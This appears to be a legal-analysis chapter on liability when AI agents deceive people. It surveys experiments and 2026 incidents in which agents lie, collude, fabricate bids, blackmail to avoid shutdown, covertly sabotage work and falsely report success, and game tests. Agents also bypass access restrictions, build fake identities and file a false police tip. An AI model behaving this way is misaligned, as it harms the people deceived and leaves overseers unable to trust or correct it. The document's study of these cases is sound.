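The obvious claim is in deceit, by the customer that paid 40,000 pounds. In version A, the owner ordered the imitation, so he knew what the AI agent would represent and wanted the clerk to act on it. The claim should succeed if the customer can prove a loss, but that is difficult because it owed the money. It might recover the cost of investigating the call or of borrowing money to pay early.

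Version B, where the owner had read about an earlier impersonation in the logs, is a stronger case for the customer than for a prosecutor. The logs serve the same purpose as Starbuck's letters, but they are better evidence because someone who could act on them certainly read them. From them, the owner knew what sort of lie to expect. A civil judge could find it more likely than not that he did not care whether the next caller was genuine, which is enough for deceit without proof that he wanted the lie. He could still answer that he thought the earlier call was a malfunction that would not recur.

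In version C, where he forbade deception and had no warning, a claim in deceit fails. He set the objective and intended his debtors to respond to calls, but he neither knew that any call would be false nor was indifferent to whether it was. *Moffatt* does not help the customer either, because the caller posed as the customer's own finance director, so the firm had not held the call out as its own. If the AI agent had phoned in the firm's name and falsely said that a court had ordered payment, an English judge would probably treat that as the firm's statement and ask whether the firm had been careless.

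The finance director could also sue, but probably not for defamation, because an instruction to pay a bill does not harm anybody's reputation. A fake confession to hiding the invoice might, but only the clerk would have heard it, and she would soon have learned that it was fake. In California the director could argue that the owner had used the director's voice for his own advantage without consent. This argument is straightforward in version A, but in version C the owner would reply that he had not used the voice and did not know whose it was.

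England's data-protection law may be more useful to the finance director. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, and someone who suffers distress because an organisation misused their data can claim compensation without proving intent. The owner would argue that he never decided to use the recording. The director would answer that the firm set the purpose, chose the tool and left the AI agent free to find its own material. No English court has ruled on that argument for an AI agent, but data-protection law is one of the few ways the owner could be held liable in version C without anyone having to claim that he lied.

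## Experiments on deceptive AI agents and on the people who instruct them, 2024 to 2026

The owner in version C of the debt-collection example relies on having had no warning. That argument is harder to make after experiments in 2025 and 2026, in which researchers tested AI agents that ran shops, answered email and wrote software. Some of the agents lied or invented identities although nobody had told them to.

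Published results like these are most relevant to negligence, because an owner who has not read the research can still be negligent if a careful person in his position would have known about the risk. They prove little about recklessness if he had never heard of them. Other experiments study the people who give the instructions. These help with proving intent, which is difficult because someone who states only a goal may still be content for the AI agent to cheat.

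### Setting a dial to "maximize profit"

Psychologists often measure cheating with a die. The participant sees a roll, reports the number and earns that many cents, and so can earn more by lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used this task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* to test whether people cheat more when software does the reporting. In their first study, 597 participants each saw the same ten rolls. Reporting all ten honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

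One group reported their die rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers assigned each person one of three ways to instruct it. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, so anyone who wanted a false report had to state it explicitly. Some chose an honest, partly dishonest or wholly dishonest set of example reports for the program to learn from. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

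Of the people who reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent of those who wrote rules asked for honest reports, compared with about half of those who chose examples and about 15 per cent of those who set the dial. A second study, with 801 participants, let people decline to use the program. About half declined, and those who used it cheated at almost the same rates as in the first study.

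Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without seeing themselves as liars. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who did not work on the study, gave Scientific American a similar explanation, that people's self-image may suffer less when they nudge someone towards a lie than when they ask for one.

The researchers showed the sets of example reports to a separate group of people and asked what a program would learn from each. For each set, the most common prediction was correct. The people who picked the dishonest examples therefore probably knew what they would get. A prosecutor could use this to argue that a vague instruction may come from someone who knows exactly what he wants.

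The argument is weaker against the owner in version C. In the die task, nobody could earn more than 35 cents honestly, so asking for more profit meant asking for false reports. But an owner can get his invoices paid through polite reminders. The experiment is a better guide to an owner who sets a target that no honest debt collector could meet. Some participants may also have thought that the researchers were allowing them to choose profit, since the dial offered it, and the sums were tiny.

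In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw each candidate's past reports and then chose who would report for them. They preferred dishonest candidates, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This experiment is closer to version B, where the owner read about an impersonation in the logs and kept the AI agent running. He also chose an agent whose record he knew, though he may have kept it for its honest work.

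### Who obeys a dishonest instruction

People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, both for a person and for a language model. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

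The researchers paid 975 other people to carry out the instructions and gave the same instructions to language models. Nearly everyone who received an honest instruction followed it. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent of the time. Many of the people refused, although refusing cost them money.

A fourth study used a tax task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers. A person or a machine then declared the income to the researchers, who took 35 per cent of the declared amount for the Red Cross. Models obeyed about 60 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the die and tax studies, people obeyed between about 25 and 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions. This time, participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines, wanting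 them to declare 83 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85 per cent for a person.

All four models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to an AI agent running today. The comparison with people matters more for the law, because an owner who wants a false phone call and has only human staff must find someone willing to make it, and anyone who refuses becomes a potential witness. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues repeated the die task with 600 people giving the instructions and a charity bearing the potential loss. They tested whether outside observers could limit the harm and found that they could. This safeguard requires someone able to observe, however, and an AI agent that calls a clerk at night has no colleague nearby to overhear it.

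### A simulated year in the vending business

The programs and models in the die task cheated because a person had asked them to. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, by contrast, studied AI agents that had only a commercial goal. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes the experiments, which they ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on business tasks. Twenty models each managed a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with 500 dollars and instructions to maximise profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

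The AI agents found suppliers, negotiated prices and dealt with customers. Some refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, and some invented company policies to avoid taking goods back. In simulations where four of them competed, several fixed prices by email. Three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up after one member found another undercutting the agreed prices. Each agent paid a fee for the computing it used, and in their reasoning logs some moved from weighing refund requests to ignoring them, because considering a request cost money.

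These examples do not show how often such things happen. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails that AI agents based on 13 models sent one another during 20 simulated years of the same vending competition. One model sorted the emails, and ordinary code then checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. The researchers classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. False claims were the most common type. About three-quarters of the AI agents sent at least one misaligned email during their year.

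The odds of a misaligned email were about 1.6 times as high when the sender was short of stock, and similarly higher when it was replying to a misaligned email. More capable models were neither better nor worse. The researchers searched the 52 of 58 archived sets of instructions that they could still read and found no mention of deception or collusion.

An owner who tells an AI agent only to collect debts gives it roughly this kind of instruction, so the study is good evidence that such an instruction can lead to lies. The 12.6 per cent is not a rate of fraud, because a false claim about stock levels can be an honest mistake and the researchers classified emails by their content, whatever the sender's reasoning showed. The recipients were other AI agents, and an agent might behave differently towards a clerk on the telephone. Both studies used the same simulation, so they do not confirm each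 other as two separate experiments would.

A later test suggests that an operator who looks only at an agent's balance might miss its deception. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 set a record in the simulation, with an average final balance of $11,182, while fabricating supplier bids.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the reasoning logs can sometimes resemble mens rea. He thinks the simplest answer may be to hold the individual managers who oversee the software responsible, assuming they monitor it, but he adds that having a person check every decision would eliminate much of the promised savings. His answer works for negligence, where a manager's duty could include monitoring, but not for fraud.

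### "Don't get into the weeds"

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that, in invented scenarios, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Models also engaged in corporate espionage and took actions that would have led to a death. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up by testing more recent models in new scenarios, one of which resembles the kind of instruction that troubles prosecutors.

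Marcus, an invented founder, is closing his company with the help of an AI agent based on GPT-5.5 working on his laptop. He asks it to tell investors that they will share $180,000. The company's files include a record of a $35,000 payment to Marcus and a note from the lawyer telling him not to send any figure until she has approved it. The AI agent sends the notices. When an investor asks why the figure is so low, Marcus asks for a reply that is "short, friendly" and doesn't "get into the weeds". The AI agent drafts one that attributes the low figure to ordinary closing costs and leaves out the payment. Later it removes the payment from a spreadsheet at his request, but it refuses to rewrite the board minutes to show that the directors had approved the payment.

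Marcus never dictates the misleading explanation. If he were real, a jury could still infer that he wanted one, because he knew about the payment and later tried to erase the record of it. His vague instruction would protect him only if the jury read it without the other evidence. The scenario's most useful lesson for real cases seems to be that the surrounding messages will often be better evidence of what someone wanted than the instruction that produced the lie.

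Departing from instructions did not always mean more deception. In another run of the same scenario, the AI agent found the evidence, passed it to the lawyer and, after Marcus had told it to stop, warned investors not to rely on the notice.

Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario about 20 times per model. They warn that they adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so a low failure rate may only mean that nobody found the version a model would fail. They also cannot be sure that models behave the same way when they recognise a test. A defence lawyer's obvious response is to attack this search, because an owner who never created anything like Marcus's situation can reasonably say that researchers had to work hard to create it.

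### When the report to the owner is false

In versions B and C, responsibility depends largely on what the owner knew. Many owners will rely on the AI agent's own summaries, which two of the studies give reasons to distrust.

In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research assistant on an AI project and had objected to an experiment. It secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported that it had run successfully, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. The eleven other models tested did so in one of 220 runs combined, although several interfered openly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more than any other model, so it is harder to know what it would do in an ordinary office.

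In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents in a laboratory their own email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. In one case, an AI agent called Ash promised a researcher who was not its owner that it would keep a secret. It later wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox. When the owner asked the next day for a public post about what had happened, Ash published an account in which it had refused a harmful request from someone in authority.

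An owner who asks an AI agent whether it has deceived anyone, and believes its denial, may honestly not know about the deception. That helps him against a charge of fraud. Relying on the agent's answer may count against him in a negligence claim, though, because reviewing the call recordings would have been a better check and taken little effort.

The AI agents in the laboratory could also be deceived about who was instructing them. They often did what strangers asked. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails that mostly had nothing to do with him, and another disclosed its owner's bank account number. The failures that Shapira and colleagues list include weak checks on whether someone claiming to be the owner really was, and defamatory claims passed between AI agents. In one of the failed attacks, an AI agent refused to help forge an email. If an outsider can give instructions in the owner's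 name, an instruction in the log does not prove that the owner gave it.

The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it does not report failure rates. It is also evidence that AI agents do not constantly devise schemes on their own. Humans prompted most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely used their tools for acting independently. This was true of Ash even when its owner told it to use them. Faulty software may partly explain why the agents used these tools so rarely.

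### Fake identities aimed at a real person

In the simulations, AI agents deceived only fictional people or software. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking skills. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained and unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organisations.

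The most serious case involved an AI agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source software project, created fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It called this its clearest example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without a specific instruction to do so.

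The test covered seven models and 122 runs. In ten of them, or about one in twelve, the institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate would be hard to call a remote risk. But the institute had given the AI agents open internet access and deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, some of the instructions contained mistakes, and the task itself was hacking. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the phrase "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, is more worried, because AI agents from several developers have repeatedly taken unauthorised routes that looked useful.

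Their views on liability are compatible, because a court could accept that the AI agent chose the deception and still blame whoever gave it a broad task, internet access and no supervision. The institute had no real-time monitoring designed for the test. A debt-collection firm would have trouble explaining a similar omission once an incident became public, although its AI agent would have had a much less suggestive task.

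The identities were invented, so even a fraudster who used them would not have committed aggravated identity theft under American law.

### When the instructions forbid cheating

The owner in version C told his AI agent not to deceive anyone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test how well they obey such prohibitions. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade getting round the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking an express rule.

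Of the AI agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' work, marked accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it had not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Single AI agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included one extra sentence saying that code passing the tests would be accepted. Team members without that sentence and with an empty file cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence described how the system would mark the work and did not permit cheating, so an owner could easily overlook its effect.

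Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 59 of 172 AI agents that saw a cheat still copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better, but mainly if it arrived before the system had accepted the cheat. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 AI agents, but all 3,055 AI agents followed the rule when those networks moved on to a second problem.

A firm creates similar conditions if it runs several AI collection agents from a shared record and marks each invoice "paid" however the money came in. If one agent succeeds by impersonating someone, others could copy it. This extrapolates from programming problems to telephone calls and may not hold. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and planted the first cheat, and fooling a faulty test is a smaller step than fooling a clerk. Results also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude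 Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

The wording of a prohibition also matters. When Köbis and colleagues added warnings to dishonest instructions, a general reminder about fairness had little effect on most models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. A customer suing the owner in version C could argue that "never pretend to be another person" would have been a better precaution than a general instruction not to deceive. The owner would reply that the bans in the experiment were countering a user's request to cheat, and that he had made no such request.

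In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested twelve language models and found that stating the penalty for breaking a rule can lead a model to treat the rule as a calculation that favours breaking it, instead of as a duty. This counts against Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal to deter AI systems with penalties, although their example was a trading system.

### What a test can prove about one owner

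No experiment shows what a particular defendant knew. Suppose a prosecutor proves that AI agents of the same kind deceive people in one test out of ten. The owner may have used a different model with different tools, or may never have heard of the test. In a fraud case, the figure mainly helps rebut an owner's claim that nobody could have imagined such deception. It becomes strong evidence only if messages or search records show that the owner had read about the risk.

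The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found nearly 700 incidents of scheming in more than 18,000 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. The incidents show that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but people tend to post what surprises them, so the count doesn't measure how often it happens.

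The best evidence in a negligence claim would probably be a new experiment on the owner's own system. An expert could give the same AI agent the same instructions, tools and unpaid invoices a hundred times, using simulated customers. If it impersonated someone in thirty runs, the customer could argue that an afternoon of testing would have revealed the danger. If it never did, the owner would have a good defence. The experiment would require the same version of the model, which the developer might no longer offer, and the AI agent might behave differently if it recognised the test.

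Jurors' sympathies may also matter, since some might resent an owner for letting a machine deal with his customers. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were no less generous when another person had chosen to let a language model decide than when the model had taken over at random, and they generally considered open delegation appropriate. This suggests that people are not automatically hostile to delegation, but generosity in an experiment is weak evidence of how jurors would assign blame after a fraud.

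The date of the call matters most in version C, because courts judge an operator's care by what he could have known at the time. An owner whose AI agent cloned a voice in early 2024 could point out that there was little public evidence of such behavior. By December 2026, an owner would have to explain why he relied on one sentence forbidding deception when the vending simulations, the fake identities and Vaid's results were already public. He would have a better defense if he had chosen a model with a good record, tested it and listened to some of its calls.

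## AI agents that acted with little direction, 2026

Two real incidents from 2026 resemble the invented version C of the debt-collection example, in which an AI agent deceives someone although its owner neither wanted nor expected it to. In February an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. In July an AI agent based on Anthropic's model Claude told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

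One incident produced false claims about a named man, and the other produced a false claim to be a witness. Neither involved a cloned voice or a fake picture of a real person, so they do not show that an AI agent has ever made a deepfake that nobody asked for. Humans requested both the Biden robocall and Grok's pictures of women.

### An attack on a programmer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. He turned down a code change that MJ Rathbun had submitted. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that he did so because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every contribution, the project had set this task aside for new programmers, and the code was not good enough.

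MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software released about two weeks earlier that lets a language model use a computer's tools unattended. After the rejection, the AI agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh says the research behind the agent's post contained obvious factual errors of the kind that language models make.

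Shambaugh and a reader reconstructed the timing from public records on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to The Shamblog, the AI agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this period and an apology before the period ended, but the attack stayed online.

The pseudonym mattered because it hid the person running the account. Shambaugh already knew that he was dealing with an AI agent, and the account identified itself as one. A reader traced its profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crabs and died in 1943, so the name may be borrowed from her, but nobody would have mistaken the account for her.

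Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of online commenters sided with the AI agent, especially when they had followed a link straight to its post. This puts him in a better position than Mark Walters, because the only person who read ChatGPT's claims about Walters did not believe them. But some of the commenters may only have disagreed with the project's policy of refusing code from AI agents, an opinion that does not depend on any false fact about Shambaugh.

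The affair also produced false quotations, which fit the definition of impersonation content more closely. The technology news site Ars Technica published an article containing AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never given. The site admitted it, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility within days, when nobody had yet come forward for MJ Rathbun.

### "You respond, dont ask me"

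The operator left the AI agent running for six days after the attack, then made contact anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs in open-source projects, set its own reminders to check messages, and blog about its work so they could follow it.

The operator's messages, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want", were mostly five to ten words long. When the AI agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the bad reaction to the attack, the operator wrote "you should act more professional" and says that was the whole reply.

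The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One clause of the statement, as Shambaugh published it, contradicts this denial: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. A lawyer could ask the operator about this in court, but not while the operator remains anonymous.

OpenClaw keeps an AI agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and can rewrite. The standard template invites the agent to change the file as it learns who it is. The version used by the agent MJ Rathbun described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, to "call things out" and not to let humans or AI intimidate it. Its only real rules were not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

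Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate prompts that trick it out of its safeguards, but this was a page of plain English. It included an instruction for the AI agent to stand its ground, but nothing about attacking anyone. The operator had also told the agent to handle disagreements by itself.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the AI agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it or had an AI write it in an ordinary chat session.

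There is strong evidence that a human did not write the posts. They appeared too quickly for anyone to have done the research by hand, and they show patterns common in AI-written text. The operator's statement has many spelling mistakes and is less focused. It also uses curly apostrophes, as a word processor would, while the AI agent's posts use straight ones.

This evidence is much less useful for deciding whether the operator ordered the post. The operator could have typed one angry sentence and done nothing more, and the software would have produced the same post at the same speed. The 59-hour run does not rule this out, because the operator could send messages throughout it.

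The AI agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a person were using it to cause trouble. There was also little reason to expect the post to attract much attention. But the operator's statement cannot be verified, and the apology in it was half-hearted. The operator may have enjoyed the publicity, or invented the personality file afterwards. A cryptocurrency called RATHBUN also appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were probably behind it.

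The 75 per cent covers two histories. In one, the operator wrote a combative personality file, and the attack was a predictable result of their carelessness. In the other, the agent itself gradually rewrote the file. The operator said they did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed. The agent had also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on and may have picked up ideas there.

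These estimates come only from the victim, but they give a rough idea of how a court might see the evidence. A claimant who had to prove that a human intended the attack would have to rely on the 20 and the 5 per cent together, which is far short of the balance of probabilities, let alone the criminal standard. A claim that the operator published the post, or was careless in letting the AI agent publish it, does not require the court to choose between the explanations, because in all of them somebody set up and controlled the account.

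### What the operator could answer for

If Shambaugh sued, the natural claim would be defamation, which is a civil wrong but not a crime in England and most American states. He would have to base it mainly on the factual errors, because calling someone selfish is usually an opinion, which American law protects. English law has a defence of honest opinion, but it fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and an operator who never read the post would have trouble claiming to have agreed with it.

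In England, an operator publishes a statement if they "participated in, or authorised" its publication. MJ Rathbun's operator created the blog, told the AI agent to post frequently and let it handle the replies. That looks like authorising posts in general, including this one, although the operator could argue that permission to write about code did not extend to writing about people.

The six days give Shambaugh a second argument. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), somebody put up a verse on the wall of a golf club, and the Court of Appeal held that the club's proprietors had published it because they could have removed it but did not. (Byrne still lost, because the court did not find the verse defamatory.) The operator could likewise have taken the attack down. They knew by then that something had gone wrong, since they had told the AI agent to behave more professionally. Shambaugh would still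 have to prove serious harm to his reputation, and his own quick reply may have prevented some of it.

Under American law, liability would also depend on fault. If Shambaugh counted as a private person, negligence would probably be enough. The operator seems to have been careless in giving a new kind of software a quarrelsome personality and letting it post to a public blog without review. The operator's best defence is that nothing like the attack had happened before, but it was foreseeable that a program told to reply to critics as it liked might make false claims about one of them.

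Recklessness is harder to establish. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, at least in the dispute over Matplotlib's policy, he would have to prove actual malice. The US Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness under this standard requires serious doubts about the truth of the statement, and that failing to investigate is not enough. Someone who never read the attack would not have had such doubts. Events in the days after publication help Shambaugh less in America, because courts there generally judge actual malice as of the time of publication.

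Where recklessness requires only awareness of a risk, the operator's own precautions would count against them. They ran the AI agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, to keep their personal data from leaking, so they had considered that it might do damage. A jury could reasonably ask why they took no precautions to protect the strangers it was writing to.

### The companies behind the model

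It is not publicly known which developer's model wrote the attack. The operator switched between models from several companies and said this meant no single company could see everything the agent was doing. None of the developers appears to have had a reason to single out this user, so a claim against them based on intention or recklessness is not realistic. A developer that only supplied the model is also unlikely to count as the publisher in England.

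Whether the developer was negligent would depend on what the model's safeguards could have caught. Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT or Claude would refuse an order to write such an attack, but he also thinks that probably nobody gave one. If he is right, testing whether a model refuses malicious requests would not show how it behaves when a user writes "respond how you want". A claimant would need to show that the developer should have tested for that too.

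OpenClaw's makers chose to let the AI agent rewrite the file that defines its personality. If the file changed without the operator's involvement, the claimant could argue that this feature caused the attack. The makers would answer that the operator could read the file at any time and had chosen to run the agent with little supervision. Security specialists had also warned strongly about the software. One whom Shambaugh quoted advised people not to use it at all, because it was only useful when it was dangerous. Such warnings weaken the operator's position, but they might also lead a judge to ask why the makers released the software in that condition.

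### A false witness in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an Anthropic AI model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed that the writer had seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

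The writer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic had set it to work "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", one of which had the tip form. The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

The tip went into the spam folder and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October by the department's account or 8 October by its own. The department called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), the department said its own safeguards had limited the damage but did not make it less serious that an AI system had presented invented information "as though it came from a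 person with knowledge of a homicide".

That is a limited kind of false identity. Claude left the name and contact fields empty, so it did not pose as any particular person, and most of the impersonation laws described earlier would not apply. But by writing "I recall seeing", it told the police that a human witness existed. Anyone reading a form that asks only for information has little chance to find out otherwise.

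False reporting is the offence that fits best. In Pennsylvania, it is a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has no such information. A person who typed the same words would very probably be guilty. In Anthropic's test, no employee knew about the tip until September, so there was no guilty mind to attribute to the company. England's offence of wasting police time also requires a person to make the false report knowingly.

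Anthropic developed and operated the agent and wrote its instructions, so nobody else shared the responsibility. It intended the test but not the tip. Whether it was reckless is debatable, because the list of prohibitions shows that somebody had considered what could go wrong on real websites. However, the Pennsylvania offence requires more than recklessness. Defamation does not fit either, because the tip identified nobody.

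If Claude had named a neighbour, a defamation claim by that neighbour might have failed. English courts protect people who complain to the police from such claims, even when the complaint is malicious, so that witnesses will come forward. A judge would have to decide whether that protection covers a company whose software invented a witness.

Negligence describes the fault best. Anthropic let a model choose and carry out tasks on real pages that nobody had selected, when it could have blocked submissions or used copies of the pages. It defended Claude's motives, writing that the model seemed only to be producing example content, "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". That may well be correct, but it makes the mistake easier to foresee, because a program that fills in forms with sample text will sooner or later do it on a form that matters. The city would have little to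 claim anyway, because the tip caused no injury and took only some staff time.

### The other actions Anthropic reported

The tip was one case in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic sorted the behaviour into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

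Besides the false tip, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Most of the other cases involved access to systems or data. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it found a script that would return any file on the university's server, used it to read the script's code, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

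These cases involve no false statement, but they are relevant to cases that do. Anthropic says that most of them are forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An AI agent that collects debts will often meet a clerk who refuses to pay, and it could get around the refusal by impersonating her boss. Anthropic's report, like the laboratory results, makes it harder for the agent's owner to say that he had no warning.

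Anthropic could no longer claim to be surprised by a second false tip. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and said that new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them. A claimant would want to use these changes to show that the original test was careless. American rules of evidence generally prevent that, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs, but they allow evidence of the changes if the company disputes that the precaution was feasible.

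### Proving who directed an AI agent

The two incidents left very different evidence. Anthropic had records of its instructions, the model and the words that Claude submitted, so it could explain almost everything once it looked. But outsiders depend on the company's own account. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification.

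In Shambaugh's case, even the operator's name is unknown. He found clues to their location and background but did not publish them, to avoid starting a witch hunt. A claimant could ask a court to make GitHub disclose what it knows about the account. In England the claimant would seek a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1973 House of Lords decision. In the United States the claimant sues an unnamed defendant and then subpoenas the website. American judges usually want some evidence first, to protect anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required a claimant to produce enough evidence to defeat a motion for summary judgment, which allows a judge to end a weak case without trial. Even if the court orders disclosure, the claimant may get only a throwaway email address.

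Using several model providers makes the search for records harder, though perhaps less than the operator hoped. A language model does not remember earlier requests, so the software running an AI agent usually sends the recent conversation with each new one. If the operator ordered the attack, the order would probably appear in the requests sent to the company whose model was running in that hour. The claimant would have to identify that company quickly, because providers often delete such records within weeks. If the operator had used a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider would have a record.

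The public GitHub records show when the AI agent acted but not what anybody had told it, so the best source of evidence is the operator's computer, which the operator controls. The copy of the personality file that the operator gave Shambaugh matches the one the agent had posted, except that the agent's copy lacks the last several lines. The match is some reassurance, but the operator also had write access to the agent's accounts. Only a dated history of the file, which Shambaugh had asked for, could show who had added the line about not standing down.

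If a defendant cannot or will not produce the logs, a court can order disclosure and, in a civil case, draw unfavourable conclusions from missing or destroyed records. A prosecutor would find it harder to use a missing log to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person instructed the agent.

An operator who ordered an attack has a reason to say that the AI agent acted alone. The excuse is most useful against claims that require intention, such as deceit or fraud. Against a negligence claim, it comes close to admitting fault, because the operator concedes that they let the software publish unsupervised. Some people also exaggerate the independence of their AI agents for attention. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study that estimated that 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook came from humans pretending to be bots.

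MJ Rathbun's account posted a comment defending its operator on the grounds that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can only add a note to an AI agent's instructions, and that this operator had given guidance only after the attack. Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on, since the account also claimed that the AI agent had deployed itself. Neither point works as a legal defense. An operator can switch an AI agent off, which is a more complete remedy than dismissal, and failing to give guidance until after the harm is a reason to find the operator careless.

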